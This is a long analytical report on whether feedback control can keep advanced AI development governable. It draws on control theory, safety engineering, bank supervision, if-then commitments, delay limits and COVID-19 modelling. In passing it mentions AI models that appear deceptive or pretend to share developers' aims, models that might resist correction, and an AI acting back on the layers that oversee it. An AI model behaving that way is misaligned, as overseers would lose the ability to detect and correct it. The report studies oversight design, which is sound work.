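# Whether feedback-based control can keep advanced AI development governable under rapid change

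## What does it mean to govern AI development by feedback?

Feedback control means repeatedly measuring a process, comparing the measurement with a target and acting to reduce the difference. Engineers build it into heating systems, autopilots and chemical plants. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced the name "cybernetics" for the wider study of control and communication in machines and living things, and managers, generals and political scientists have borrowed from it ever since. Some people now hope to govern advanced AI on the same principle. Companies and states would watch what new AI systems do, compare that with what they intended, correct the course of development, and fix their own rules where these prove weak. Others answer that such controls react too late and detect too little, that the people responsible only partly carry them out, and that they break down when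 the technology changes fastest.

This kind of governance applies to AI development, meaning the decisions companies and states make about training, testing and releasing AI systems. Keeping a particular model within bounds is a narrower engineering task, and it matters here as the innermost part of governing development.

### The parts of a control loop

A control loop is the full circuit of observing, judging, deciding and acting on a process, and a household thermostat has all its parts. The resident sets a target, say 20°C, and a thermometer measures the temperature (observing). The device compares the reading with the target (judging) and switches the heating on or off (acting). The delay is the few minutes between a drop in temperature and the radiators making up for it.

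The last part is gain, the strength of the correction for a given error. A boiler that can vary its output shows it more clearly than one that only switches on and off:

*heat supplied = gain × (target temperature − measured temperature)*

With a gain of 500 watts per degree, a heater supplies 1,000 watts to a room that is two degrees too cold. Too little gain leaves the room chilly, and too much can heat it past the target, especially when the delay is long. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control engineering textbook, describes two further terms that engineers often add. One keeps growing while an error persists, and the other responds to how fast the error is changing, so the correction partly accounts for where the error is heading.

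Bank supervision in the United States has the same parts. The target is a minimum level of capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* sorts banks by their distance from that minimum: a "well capitalized" bank significantly exceeds it on every relevant measure, and an "undercapitalized" bank misses it on at least one. Financial reports and examiners' visits serve as the sensors. The law fixes much of the gain, or strength of the response, in advance. Under the rules in the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2010), an undercapitalized institution had to submit a plan for restoring its capital, accept limits on growth and on payments to its owners, and ask permission before certain acquisitions or new lines of business. If it became "significantly undercapitalized", the supervisor also restricted its activities and its payments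 on subordinated debt.

Unlike a thermostat, this loop depends on people, who add delay. FedFin (2023), a consultancy memo, describes a Federal Reserve concern about Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023: examiners hesitate to intervene while a bank's earnings are strong. The controller (whoever acts on the feedback, here the supervisor) can have information well before being willing to act on it.

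### Plans, feedback and runaway loops

Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute imagines heating a house without feedback. A controller measures the outdoor temperature and calculates from it how long the furnace should run. Running the furnace doesn't change the outdoor temperature, so the controller's measurements can't show whether the house is warm. To calculate the running time correctly, it would also need data on the heat of the furnace flame, which windows are open, the wind and the sunlight. Measuring the room temperature, as a thermostat does, is far easier. Engineers call the first method open-loop control and the second closed-loop control. A law that permanently fixed how much computing power a developer may use to train a model, regardless of what the resulting models turned out to do, would be open-loop governance.

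Sometimes, though, only acting in advance works. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001), point out that feedback can correct an error only after the error appears. This works because most deviations start small and grow slowly, but it is too late against a sudden or very fast disturbance. Their example is a person facing a gun, who has to move before the bullet hits. They call action on early warning "feedforward" and passive protection, such as an insulated wall, "buffering". Any serious scheme for AI would combine all three. Tests before release are largely feedforward, incident reports are feedback, and a secure computing environment is a buffer. Governing by feedback means using observed results to correct the feedforward and buffering.

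Feedback can also make things worse. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which reduces deviations. Positive feedback amplifies them, as when someone puts a live microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Bar-Yam's examples are a rabbit population explosion, a stampede and an arms race. AI development also has positive feedback loops. One company's release can push a rival to release sooner, and AI systems that speed up AI research help produce more capable successors. Negative feedback has to be strong and fast enough to contain these loops.

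### The layers around an AI system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of software and complex systems, developed the most widely used model of how such loops are layered. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a control problem. It argues that accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, whether or not any component breaks. For example, the Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software interpreted sensor noise as a touchdown and failed to control the descent.

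Leveson arranges controllers in a hierarchy. Each level constrains the one below through laws, standards, budgets or work instructions, and needs reports from below to know whether the constraints hold. One hierarchy covers development, another covers operation, and information has to pass between them. She names four ways control can fail at any level: nobody is responsible for a constraint, the instructions are inadequate, the level below does not carry them out, or the reports about what happened get lost or misread. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* involved the last of these. Earlier flights had produced data on O-ring damage, and engineers had voiced worries about cold weather. But nobody entered the known lack of a working backup seal in the relevant NASA centre's database, and the people who decided to launch did not know of it.

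For AI, the innermost feedback loop runs between a model and its developer's safety team. The team sees test results, logs of what the model did and, as far as its methods allow, some of the model's internal workings. It can retrain the model, remove its access to tools or advise against release. Beren Millidge's post *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) describes this loop in engineering terms (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself). The sensors are evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and methods for interpreting a model's internals. The actuators, which act on the model, include further training and direct edits.

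Company leaders see what the safety team reports to them, along with revenue forecasts and news of competitors. They control budgets, release dates and company policy, and can stop a project. Regulators learn from legally required disclosures, inspectors, whistleblowers and accidents. Depending on their powers, they can set standards, impose penalties or refuse permission. Courts see only the cases that someone brings, mostly after harm has occurred, but they can award damages and issue binding orders. The public sees products, press reports and harms, and acts through votes, purchases, lawsuits and protest.

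Other states see the least, though they can study released models, follow the trade in chips and use their intelligence services. They can respond with negotiation, export controls or a faster programme of their own. The highest level in Leveson's general diagram is the national legislature. No higher level can impose constraints on states unless they create one by treaty, so this outermost loop can easily become the arms race on Bar-Yam's list.

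Higher layers of control generally have more authority, but they see less of what is happening and respond more slowly. Leveson observes that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current technology. A common remedy is to delegate responsibility to lower levels, which get information sooner. She would rather have company management take responsibility for safety, since it directly controls design, with government stepping in where companies are unwilling or unable. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a Future of Life Foundation staff member that shares its title with Leveson's book, calls this a dilemma and argues that it is especially bad for AI. The layer that can respond fastest also has the most to gain from continuing development. The essay adds that a capable AI system, unlike a valve or an O-ring, can act back on any of the layers above it.

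Several researchers have applied Leveson's method to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes a company's internal roles and processes in the control hierarchy it analyses, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models AI governance as such a hierarchy. The method's track record comes from fields like aviation and energy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to loss of control over AI, but describes its use for AI at or above human level as an open question with no evidence yet.

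### Correcting the process and correcting the rules

When a supervisor orders a weak bank to raise capital, the supervisor corrects the process under existing rules. When the rules themselves are the problem, a second-level correction changes the rules, measures or targets of the control loop. More than 1,600 American banks closed or needed financial help in the 1980s and early 1990s, which raised fundamental questions about whether supervision worked, according to a history by the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer. Congress responded in 1991 with a second-level correction, writing prompt corrective action into law. The regulator of national banks made another after Silicon Valley Bank failed, adopting a policy that, according to FedFin, presumes public enforcement in listed circumstances, including deteriorating trends.

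Much of the dispute about AI concerns this second level. Few people doubt that a company can retrain a model that fails a known test. It is much less clear that anyone will notice when the test measures the wrong thing and change the test, the threshold or the law before the next generation of models arrives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to re-set goals as one of four conditions for being in control at all. The others are a working control loop, enough different responses to match the disturbances (Ashby's "requisite variety"), and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

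Adaptive governance and cybernetic governance are often mentioned together, but they mean different things. *Adaptive governance* consists of rules that include a procedure for reviewing and revising them in light of evidence. A statute that requires a regulator to re-examine its thresholds every year and publish its reasons for keeping them is adaptive, even if its drafters never thought about control theory. *Cybernetic governance* is explicitly designed as a set of control loops. An ambitious attempt was Project Cybersyn in Chile, where from 1971 to 1973 the British management theorist Stafford Beer tried to steer nationalised industry with near-real-time data from factories. A cybernetic scheme need not be adaptive. For example, a table of automatic penalties can work as a control loop but keep the wrong thresholds for decades.

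The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word *antifragile* for things that gain from shocks and errors, whereas robust things merely withstand them. To call AI governance antifragile is to predict that failures will leave it better able to cope than it was before. This is a much stronger claim than saying that it responds to feedback, because a regulator can revise its rules after every accident and still end up weaker if the accidents do damage faster than the revisions repair it.

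### What "governable" means

In this report, AI development is governable if identifiable people can detect a serious problem and change the outcome while it can still be changed. This is a weaker condition than control of every AI system. It can be met even if some models misbehave, some companies break the rules, and nobody can predict what the next system will do. In banking, for example, the FDIC says the purpose of prompt corrective action is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. Banks still fail under that regime, and a supervisor who closes one in time to limit the loss has succeeded.

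Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so it always matters who is in control and at what level. Losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A delivery company, for example, controls its deliveries through routes, rules and bonuses without steering the vehicles itself. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, call control a collapsing fantasy and hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives the pair recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, come very close to their own definition of control. That definition seems more useful for governing companies and states, because it distinguishes the cases where such shaping works from those where it does not.

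A market that eventually punishes reckless firms does not meet this definition, because no identifiable person decides anything. An inquiry that explains a disaster afterwards does not meet it either, and neither does a safety team that sees the danger but has no power to stop a release. Development would also not be governable if a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed, however well institutions handled everything else. Governable development can still have bad results, because people who can change an outcome may choose badly.

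### The sceptical claim

The opposing case says that feedback controls are brittle, that people carry them out imperfectly, and that they fail when change is fast.

A brittle control handles the disturbances its designers foresaw and fails abruptly outside that range. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's post objects that the target for a well-behaved AI is vague and that nobody can reliably measure a model's distance from it, adding that "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them". A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Control Problem* makes the stronger claim that the world with which an advanced AI interacts is too complex for any finite machinery to measure completely or keep modelling. That complexity alone does not rule out feedback control, since a thermostat works without a model of the weather. The LessWrong commenter's objection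 is harder to answer, because even a thermostat has to measure the temperature it controls.

Execution can be imperfect even without exotic technology, as it was when the examiners hesitated over a profitable bank and when NASA launched *Challenger*. The sceptic expects similar failures from AI companies and their regulators, who would be under greater commercial pressure and have less experience.

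Speed is the issue most specific to AI. It leaves less time for a correction to help, and it disrupts coordination within the control structure because some parts modernise before others. Leveson's example is from 1994, when American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters' newer, jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones, and nobody had told the pilots to switch to a compatible type.

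A defender of feedback can answer each charge separately, because people can revise a brittle rule, tighten lax enforcement and speed up a slow check. But these are corrections to the feedback system itself, and they also require time and willing institutions. The sceptic's case is strongest when a system has all three faults, so that its rules go out of date faster than anyone repairs them.

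## Why might feedback succeed where fixed rules fail?

### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument for revisable rules is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, companies have invested, users have adapted, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

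Legislators who write a fixed rule early have to guess at the harms and can't correct the rule if they guess wrong, but if they wait, they face an industry strong enough to resist them. If they expect to revise the rule, they can act early on a guess and set up a way to correct it before the industry becomes entrenched.

Collingridge drew a similar conclusion, although Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies. He wanted decisions about technology to be corrigible, meaning easy to put right, and insensitive to error, meaning that people discover a mistake soon, fix it quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. He advised keeping several technical options open and, where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, favoring those with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money.

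Collingridge also described obstacles to correcting a technology. Competition can narrow attention to a single line of development, and experts with a stake in it shield it from criticism. Large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to redirect. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Advanced AI has most of these features, including intense rivalry and huge capital costs, so by Collingridge's criteria it will be hard to correct.

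In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compares the dilemma with some forty years of risk regulation and concludes that it is real but often milder than it sounds. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began cleaning them up, but the controls did catch up. Controls worked best where a new product caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. Parson counts late control as a success only "if nature is sufficiently forgiving", with no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

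He puts AI in a harder group with synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which are loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on how people use them. For these, he would have governments intervene earlier and on weaker evidence than usual, using controls they can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. He acknowledges that this would move some authority from elected bodies to technical agencies.

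### Steering a rocket to Mars

Beren Millidge argues for feedback in a 2025 post that treats a self-improving AI as a control problem. He imagines a world whose engineers understand physics but have never thought of steering, so they plan to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Turbulence and uneven thrust tilt the rocket slightly on the way up, and the error grows with distance. On a straight path of 200 million kilometres, an error of one degree would make the rocket miss Mars, which is less than 7,000 kilometres across, by about 3.5 million kilometres.

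Scientists in this world could correctly show that no launch will ever be precise enough, and some would wrongly conclude that nobody can ever reach Mars. Real spacecraft measure their course and fire thrusters to correct it, so nobody has to predict the turbulence.

Millidge thinks much of the writing on AI safety wrongly assumes that developers must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts improving itself, because any small error would grow with each round. He agrees that this plan is hopeless. But if people check and correct the AI after every round, they only need to start with a decent model and keep it near the target. He suggests that some existing models, such as Anthropic's Claude, may already be good enough.

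He claims several advantages for feedback, and some simple arithmetic makes them easier to judge. Suppose an error grows by half at every step:

*next error = 1.5 × current error*

An error of 1 becomes about 58 after ten steps. Starting a hundred times more precisely only buys about eleven extra steps before the error is just as large. Now suppose a controller subtracts an amount equal to the current error at each step:

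*next error = 1.5 × current error − 1 × current error = 0.5 × current error*

The error halves every time, and after ten steps only about a thousandth of it is left. Feedback has made a perfect start unnecessary.

The controller can also work with a poor model of the process. The same correction shrinks the error whether the true growth factor is 1.2 or 1.9, so a rough estimate of the growth rate is enough. If the growth factor is above 2, the correction is too weak and the error grows.

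Finally, the controller can be much simpler than what it controls. Here it does one subtraction, however complicated the process behind the growth. Millidge points to thermostats, which regulate temperature despite complicated heat flows. More speculatively, he points to hunger and thirst, simple signals that steer the behaviour of complex animals fairly well. He takes this as a reason to hope that people could control a very capable AI with relatively simple systems.

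These advantages come with conditions, most of which Millidge sets out himself:

- **Sensors.** Developers need tests that detect most of the ways a model's values could drift, and the tests have to be quick enough to run in every round. He expects that seeing everything relevant inside a model will require significant advances in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.
- **Means of correction.** There must be a lever for each kind of drift, and it has to push in a known direction. If turning up a dial marked "go left" sends you right, he writes, you are doomed from the beginning. In the arithmetic above, adding the correction instead of subtracting it would multiply the error by 2.5 at every step.
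- **A defined target.** Someone has to specify good values precisely enough to calculate how far a model is from them.
- **Short delay.** A long enough delay can make a controllable process uncontrollable, and how long is too long depends on how fast the process moves.

Millidge thinks delay is easier to handle in AI than in the physical world, because developers could pause the model after each round of improvement. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), Anthropic has announced a similar measure, a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help develop its successor. The vague target, which the LessWrong commenter on Millidge's post objected to, is a bigger problem than delay.

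### Rules for a system nobody can forecast

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reaches similar conclusions about public rules from the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the parts. The paper argues that AI is such a system because new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, the output of one model ends up in the training data of the next, and a flaw in a widely used model can spread to everything built on it. Governments therefore need rules that don't depend on good forecasts.

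Kolt and colleagues want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale. They point out that the case for strong action can weaken as knowledge improves. Closing a border can stop a disease that has barely arrived, but it may achieve little later, when officials have far better data. Scale matters because human reviewers can't keep up with a tool that a great many firms use at once, so some oversight may have to be automated, even though automated checks have flaws.

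On structure, they recommend institutions that keep collecting evidence and revising their rules. Major AI frameworks already allow for revision in different ways:

| Framework | How it can change |
|---|---|
| US NIST risk management framework (2023) | The agency regularly reviews this voluntary "living document", with public input |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | The measures are interim, and a later AI law is likely to replace them |
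| US executive order on AI (2023) | A president can modify or revoke it, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The Act is hard to amend, but officials can change key provisions and add standards and a code of practice |

None of these mechanisms specifies what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues see some merit in this, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency and regulators need discretion. But it will also make it hard for outsiders to show that a regulator has ignored evidence. The fate of the executive order suggests another problem, which is that a rule that is easy to revise is also easy to abolish for reasons other than new evidence.

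They argue that regulators should sometimes act before having conclusive proof. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim tests suggest a dangerous capability, before the final results arrive. Their reason is that delay multiplies harm that spreads through connected systems, whereas early precautions often add only a steady expense. If a harm doubled every month, waiting six months would make it 64 times as large, while six months of extra safeguards would cost about six times as much as one month.

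This reasoning applies only to harms that spread in this way, and Kolt and colleagues limit it accordingly. Their example is a failing AI system connected to critical infrastructure. A regulator who acts on weak evidence will raise more false alarms, and each does some harm. False alarms are easier to accept if the regulator can withdraw a mistaken rule quickly, so early action and revisable rules support each other. Kolt and colleagues leave the thresholds for particular settings to future work.

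### If-then commitments

AI companies already use one design of this kind, the if-then commitment, which names a capability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these commitments a key part of leading developers' published safety frameworks.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The worry is that a model could give expert advice to someone who wants to build a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "tripwire" is the point at which the model's advice would give them a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 per cent.

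Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy or keep the model.

Nobody can test this tripwire directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a useful adviser to someone building a weapon, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire. In control terms, the tripwire is feedforward, because it acts on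 early warning. Developers use feedback when they find that a test or safeguard works badly and rewrite the commitment.

One political advantage of feedback is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect it soon get safeguards if it appears, while those who doubt it will ever come pay for little more than testing.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, watches and improves. He thinks the alternative is to wait for a mature science of AI risk, which could take decades. He suggests critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president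 and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much latitude companies deserve.

Anthropic has revised its framework in this way. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company also keeps a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), of safety goals it has completed or significantly changed.

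In November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current ones. This is close to what Kolt and colleagues recommend, because Anthropic did not wait for a model that had clearly crossed the threshold.

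Other commitments take effect later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that requires a halt only after a model has passed the critical threshold. By then the dangerous model already exists, possibly without adequate safeguards, and may have been dangerous for some time before anyone detected it.

People may also get used to things they once found alarming. A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, describes what an if-then commitment might have looked like in 2020. It might have told developers to pause if an AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share their aims. According to the post, models have now done or nearly done these things, so companies should pause. No company made that promise in 2020, so none has broken it. But the exercise exposes a weakness in revisable rules, because the same flexibility that lets developers correct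 a badly drawn threshold also lets them move one that is merely inconvenient.

### Gradual deployment

A developer can also release a model to a few users, watch what happens and widen access in stages. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a simple way to express the benefit:

*expected harm = exposure × expected harm with public access*

Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface, and lower when only approved users have access. It can rise above 1 when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If public access to a model would add $1 billion of expected harm a year, and restricting it to approved users reduced exposure to 0.1, the expected harm would fall to $100 million a year. These figures are invented, and the exposure values that Anterola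 and colleagues use are also illustrative assumptions.

Gradual deployment follows Collingridge's advice about error. A mistake does less harm while few people have the model, and their use of it helps inform the next decision. A small trial can still miss rare harms, or harms that only appear when millions of people use a system. The developer also has to be able to go back a stage. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

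*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing thresholds mostly set out what developers should do and rarely address who may obtain a capability. It proposes tiers of access based on the same thresholds and tests. Such tiers can limit harm from users but do little about a model that is already dangerous inside the developer's own systems.

### From one model to an industry

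Millidge writes about the values of a single model. He expects its developers to control the computers it runs on, have access to its weights and code, and be able to stop the process. Nobody has that much control over AI development as a whole. He also assumes that the model starts near the target and does not strongly resist correction. Whether AI systems would resist is a separate problem, but companies and states already resist rules that threaten their plans.

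Of feedback's advantages, the reduced need for a perfect start applies best to AI governance. A government can begin with a crude rule and improve it, as long as early mistakes leave time for repair. Millidge makes a similar exception for rockets, since steering can't save one launched straight at the ground. A rule that let a developer publish the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model would also be a mistake that left no time for repair.

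Revision is also harder for governments than for companies. Karnofsky notes that a company can publish as many new versions of its framework as it likes, whereas every change to a law means another political battle. He suggests, among other things, that laws require companies to publish risk practices and submit to outside audits, but leave the details to the companies. This makes revision easier because the companies that the law is meant to restrain do much of it themselves.

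Feedback control can work with a poor model of the system it controls, but this advantage carries over only partly to AI regulation. Regulators don't have to predict the industry in detail, but they do need to know whether an intervention will increase or reduce harm. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that they often can't count on knowing this. Companies adapt to rules, and harm moves to places where monitoring is weaker, so tighter control doesn't reliably reduce harm. For instance, strict tests before public release might lead a company to keep its best models in-house for longer, where outsiders see less of what they do.

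Paz argues mostly from general properties of complex systems, so the paper is better evidence that interventions can go wrong than that AI rules usually do. A regulator who notices a rule going wrong can change it, for example by extending the tests to internal use. Paz also recommends monitoring and repeated revision, so the objection applies more strongly to fixed rules than to feedback-based control.

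The rocket story has no counterpart to the rivalry between AI companies. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts weaker triggers, others will feel pressure to match it. They cite a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which nine of twelve published company policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. But companies define these thresholds differently. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would be likely to cause, so the same model could trigger one and not the other. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a threshold category in its February 2026 policy.

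Karnofsky's example of an "escape clause" shows how rivals' control loops affect each other. Under such a clause, a company may abandon its commitments if a developer that doesn't follow them is close to building more capable models. This protects careful companies from losing to careless ones, but one careless company could also release all the others from their promises. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, and accept that enforcing these thresholds would require an oversight body with real powers.

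A simple controller needs something simple to measure. A thermostat needs only the temperature, and a bank supervisor can do a lot with a few capital ratios. Anterola and colleagues look for similar measures in AI. For automated AI research, they would track the rate of AI progress, establish a trend and check whether a new model departs from it. A regulator could use this to detect that development had sped up, but not to determine whether it was still safe. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

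## How much delay can control tolerate when capabilities grow exponentially?

If an error grows by half at every step, a controller that subtracts the whole current error will halve it each time. This assumes that the controller knows the current error and that the correction takes effect at once. Suppose instead that the controller's information is one step old:

*next error = 1.5 × current error − 1 × previous error*

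Now the error swings above and below zero indefinitely, because each correction responds to a situation that has already changed. Subtracting only 0.6 times the previous error still works, but if the information is two steps old, no correction of fixed strength does. Subtracting half the old error or less lets the error keep growing, and subtracting more causes swings that get larger each time.

### Where the limit comes from

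The same thing happens when change is continuous. Let *x* be the amount by which some hazard exceeds the level that its controllers accept. The hazard grows at rate *a*, and the controllers push back with strength *k*, but their correction depends on what *x* was a time *τ* ago:

*x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)*

Here *x′(t)* is how fast the hazard is changing. For a hazard that doubles every four months, *a* is about 0.17 per month.

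The correction must be stronger than the growth, so *k* has to exceed *a*. It must also not be so strong that it causes growing swings. To find where these begin, look for the *k* at which the hazard swings with constant size, at some frequency *ω*. Putting such a swing into the equation gives two conditions:

*a = k·cos(ωτ)* and *ω = k·sin(ωτ)*

Dividing the second by the first, and then dividing both sides by *ωτ*, gives:

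*tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (aτ)*

For angles between zero and a quarter turn, the tangent is larger than the angle, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in that range only if *aτ* is less than 1. Then any *k* between *a* and *a*/cos(*ωτ*) brings the hazard down. If *aτ* is 1 or more, no *k* works, because strengthening the correction past *a* starts a second growing motion before it has ended the first.

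A hazard growing at rate *a* doubles every 0.693/*a*, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. A correction must therefore take effect before the hazard has grown by a factor of about 2.7.

Control becomes difficult well before this point, because the range of workable strengths narrows:

| Delay, in doubling times | Strength of correction that works |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 to 5.7 times the growth rate |
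| 0.72 | 1 to 2.5 times |
| 1.08 | 1 to 1.5 times |
| 1.30 | 1 to 1.17 times |
| 1.44 or more | none |

At a delay of 1.3 doubling times, regulators would have to get the strength of their response right to within about 17 per cent, and nobody can predict the effect of an AI rule that precisely.

MIT lecture notes give a simpler way to reach the same limit. In practice, a delay of *τ* limits a control loop's speed of response to about 1/*τ*, and the loop has to respond faster than the hazard grows. The notes recommend a more cautious limit of 0.6/*τ*. *Stabilization of all-pole unstable delay processes by simple controllers* (2010) gives complete conditions for stabilizing a wider class of processes that combine delay with runaway growth.

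### Predicting ahead

A controller that knows the delay and the growth rate can overcome this limit by forecasting. It multiplies the old measurement by the growth expected since then, adjusts for corrections that have been made but haven't yet taken effect, and acts on the result. Regulators do something similar when they write a rule for the models they expect in a year. With a perfect forecast, this works for any length of delay.

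But a controller that forecasts the hazard by multiplying an old reading by *e^(aτ)*, the hazard's growth factor over the delay, also multiplies any measurement error by that factor. The lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) give *e^(aτ)* as a lower bound on the peak amplification of both measurement noise and outside disturbances, so better design can't remove the problem. The bound exists because a shock that arrives just after the last measurement grows for the whole delay before anyone can respond to it.

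The forecast also has to be accurate. According to Åström, control is sure to survive an error in the controller's model of the process if the relative error is smaller than one divided by the amplification of noise. Suppose a hazard doubles every four months. With a two-month delay, it grows by a factor of 1.4 before the correction arrives, so the model can be wrong by at most about 70 per cent. With a 24-month delay, it grows by a factor of 64, and the model can be wrong by at most 1.6 per cent. These are best cases, and a real controller would tolerate less error.

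Regulators also rarely know how long their own response will take. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that when a process grows exponentially, any standard linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate uncertain delay only up to a finite limit, though controllers whose settings vary over time can in theory exceed it. An unpredictable legislative timetable is therefore a problem in addition to the length of the delay.

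In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) warns engineers not to expect clever mathematics to overcome such limits. He compares control design to digging a ditch. Feedback that reduces errors changing at one speed enlarges errors at another, just as digging piles up dirt beside the hole, and the increase is larger when the process is unstable. Several teams designing controls for the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, learned late that no controller could achieve the normal safety margins, given the aircraft's instability and the limits of its structure and computers. It flew only because the designers obtained an exemption from the specifications.

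Engineers therefore try to stay far below the theoretical limit. Åström's rule for robust control is that *aτ* should be under 0.33, a delay of about half a doubling time. In his example, a person with a reaction time of 0.07 seconds who is balancing a stick on one hand needs a stick longer than about half a metre, because shorter ones fall too quickly.

### A test from the pandemic

In early 2020, governments had to control a COVID-19 epidemic that was doubling every few days, using information more than a week old. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) studied this as a problem of delayed feedback.

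In Casella's model, people catch the virus, become infectious, stay ill for a while after they stop infecting others, and then recover. Restrictions on social life reduce the rate of infection. Officials see only reported cases, which lag behind infections because patients usually get tested after serious symptoms appear and laboratories take time to return results. Casella adjusted the model by hand until it matched national data from China, Italy, France and the UK.

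The fitted reporting delays were 9 to 12 days. Cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days after some early slowing but before the lockdowns took effect. The delay was therefore between 1.7 and 2.8 doubling times in each country, already above the limit of 1.44. Casella allows another two to four days for governments to decide on and carry out their measures.

Casella's own condition for feasible control is much stricter, requiring a delay of less than 0.225 doubling times. It leaves a margin for error because governments didn't know how well their measures worked. One study he cites estimated that a lockdown reduced transmission by about half, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent. With the delays of 2020, control would have met this condition only while each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. At the start of the outbreaks, each infected person infected between 3.6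 and 4.0 others. Halving the delay would have raised the limit only to 1.2.

This is why Casella thought fine-tuned "mitigation" could fail. Under this strategy, which the UK followed until 16 March 2020, a government lets the virus spread at a planned rate and adjusts restrictions to keep hospitals from overflowing. Each adjustment responds to the epidemic as it was one or two doublings earlier, and nobody knows exactly how strong the adjustment is.

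Early suppression avoids most of this difficulty. A government's restrictions don't have to be exactly right, as long as they are strong enough that each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, which makes the epidemic shrink. In Casella's fits, all four lockdowns achieved this, although the UK's only just did, at 0.97 infections per patient.

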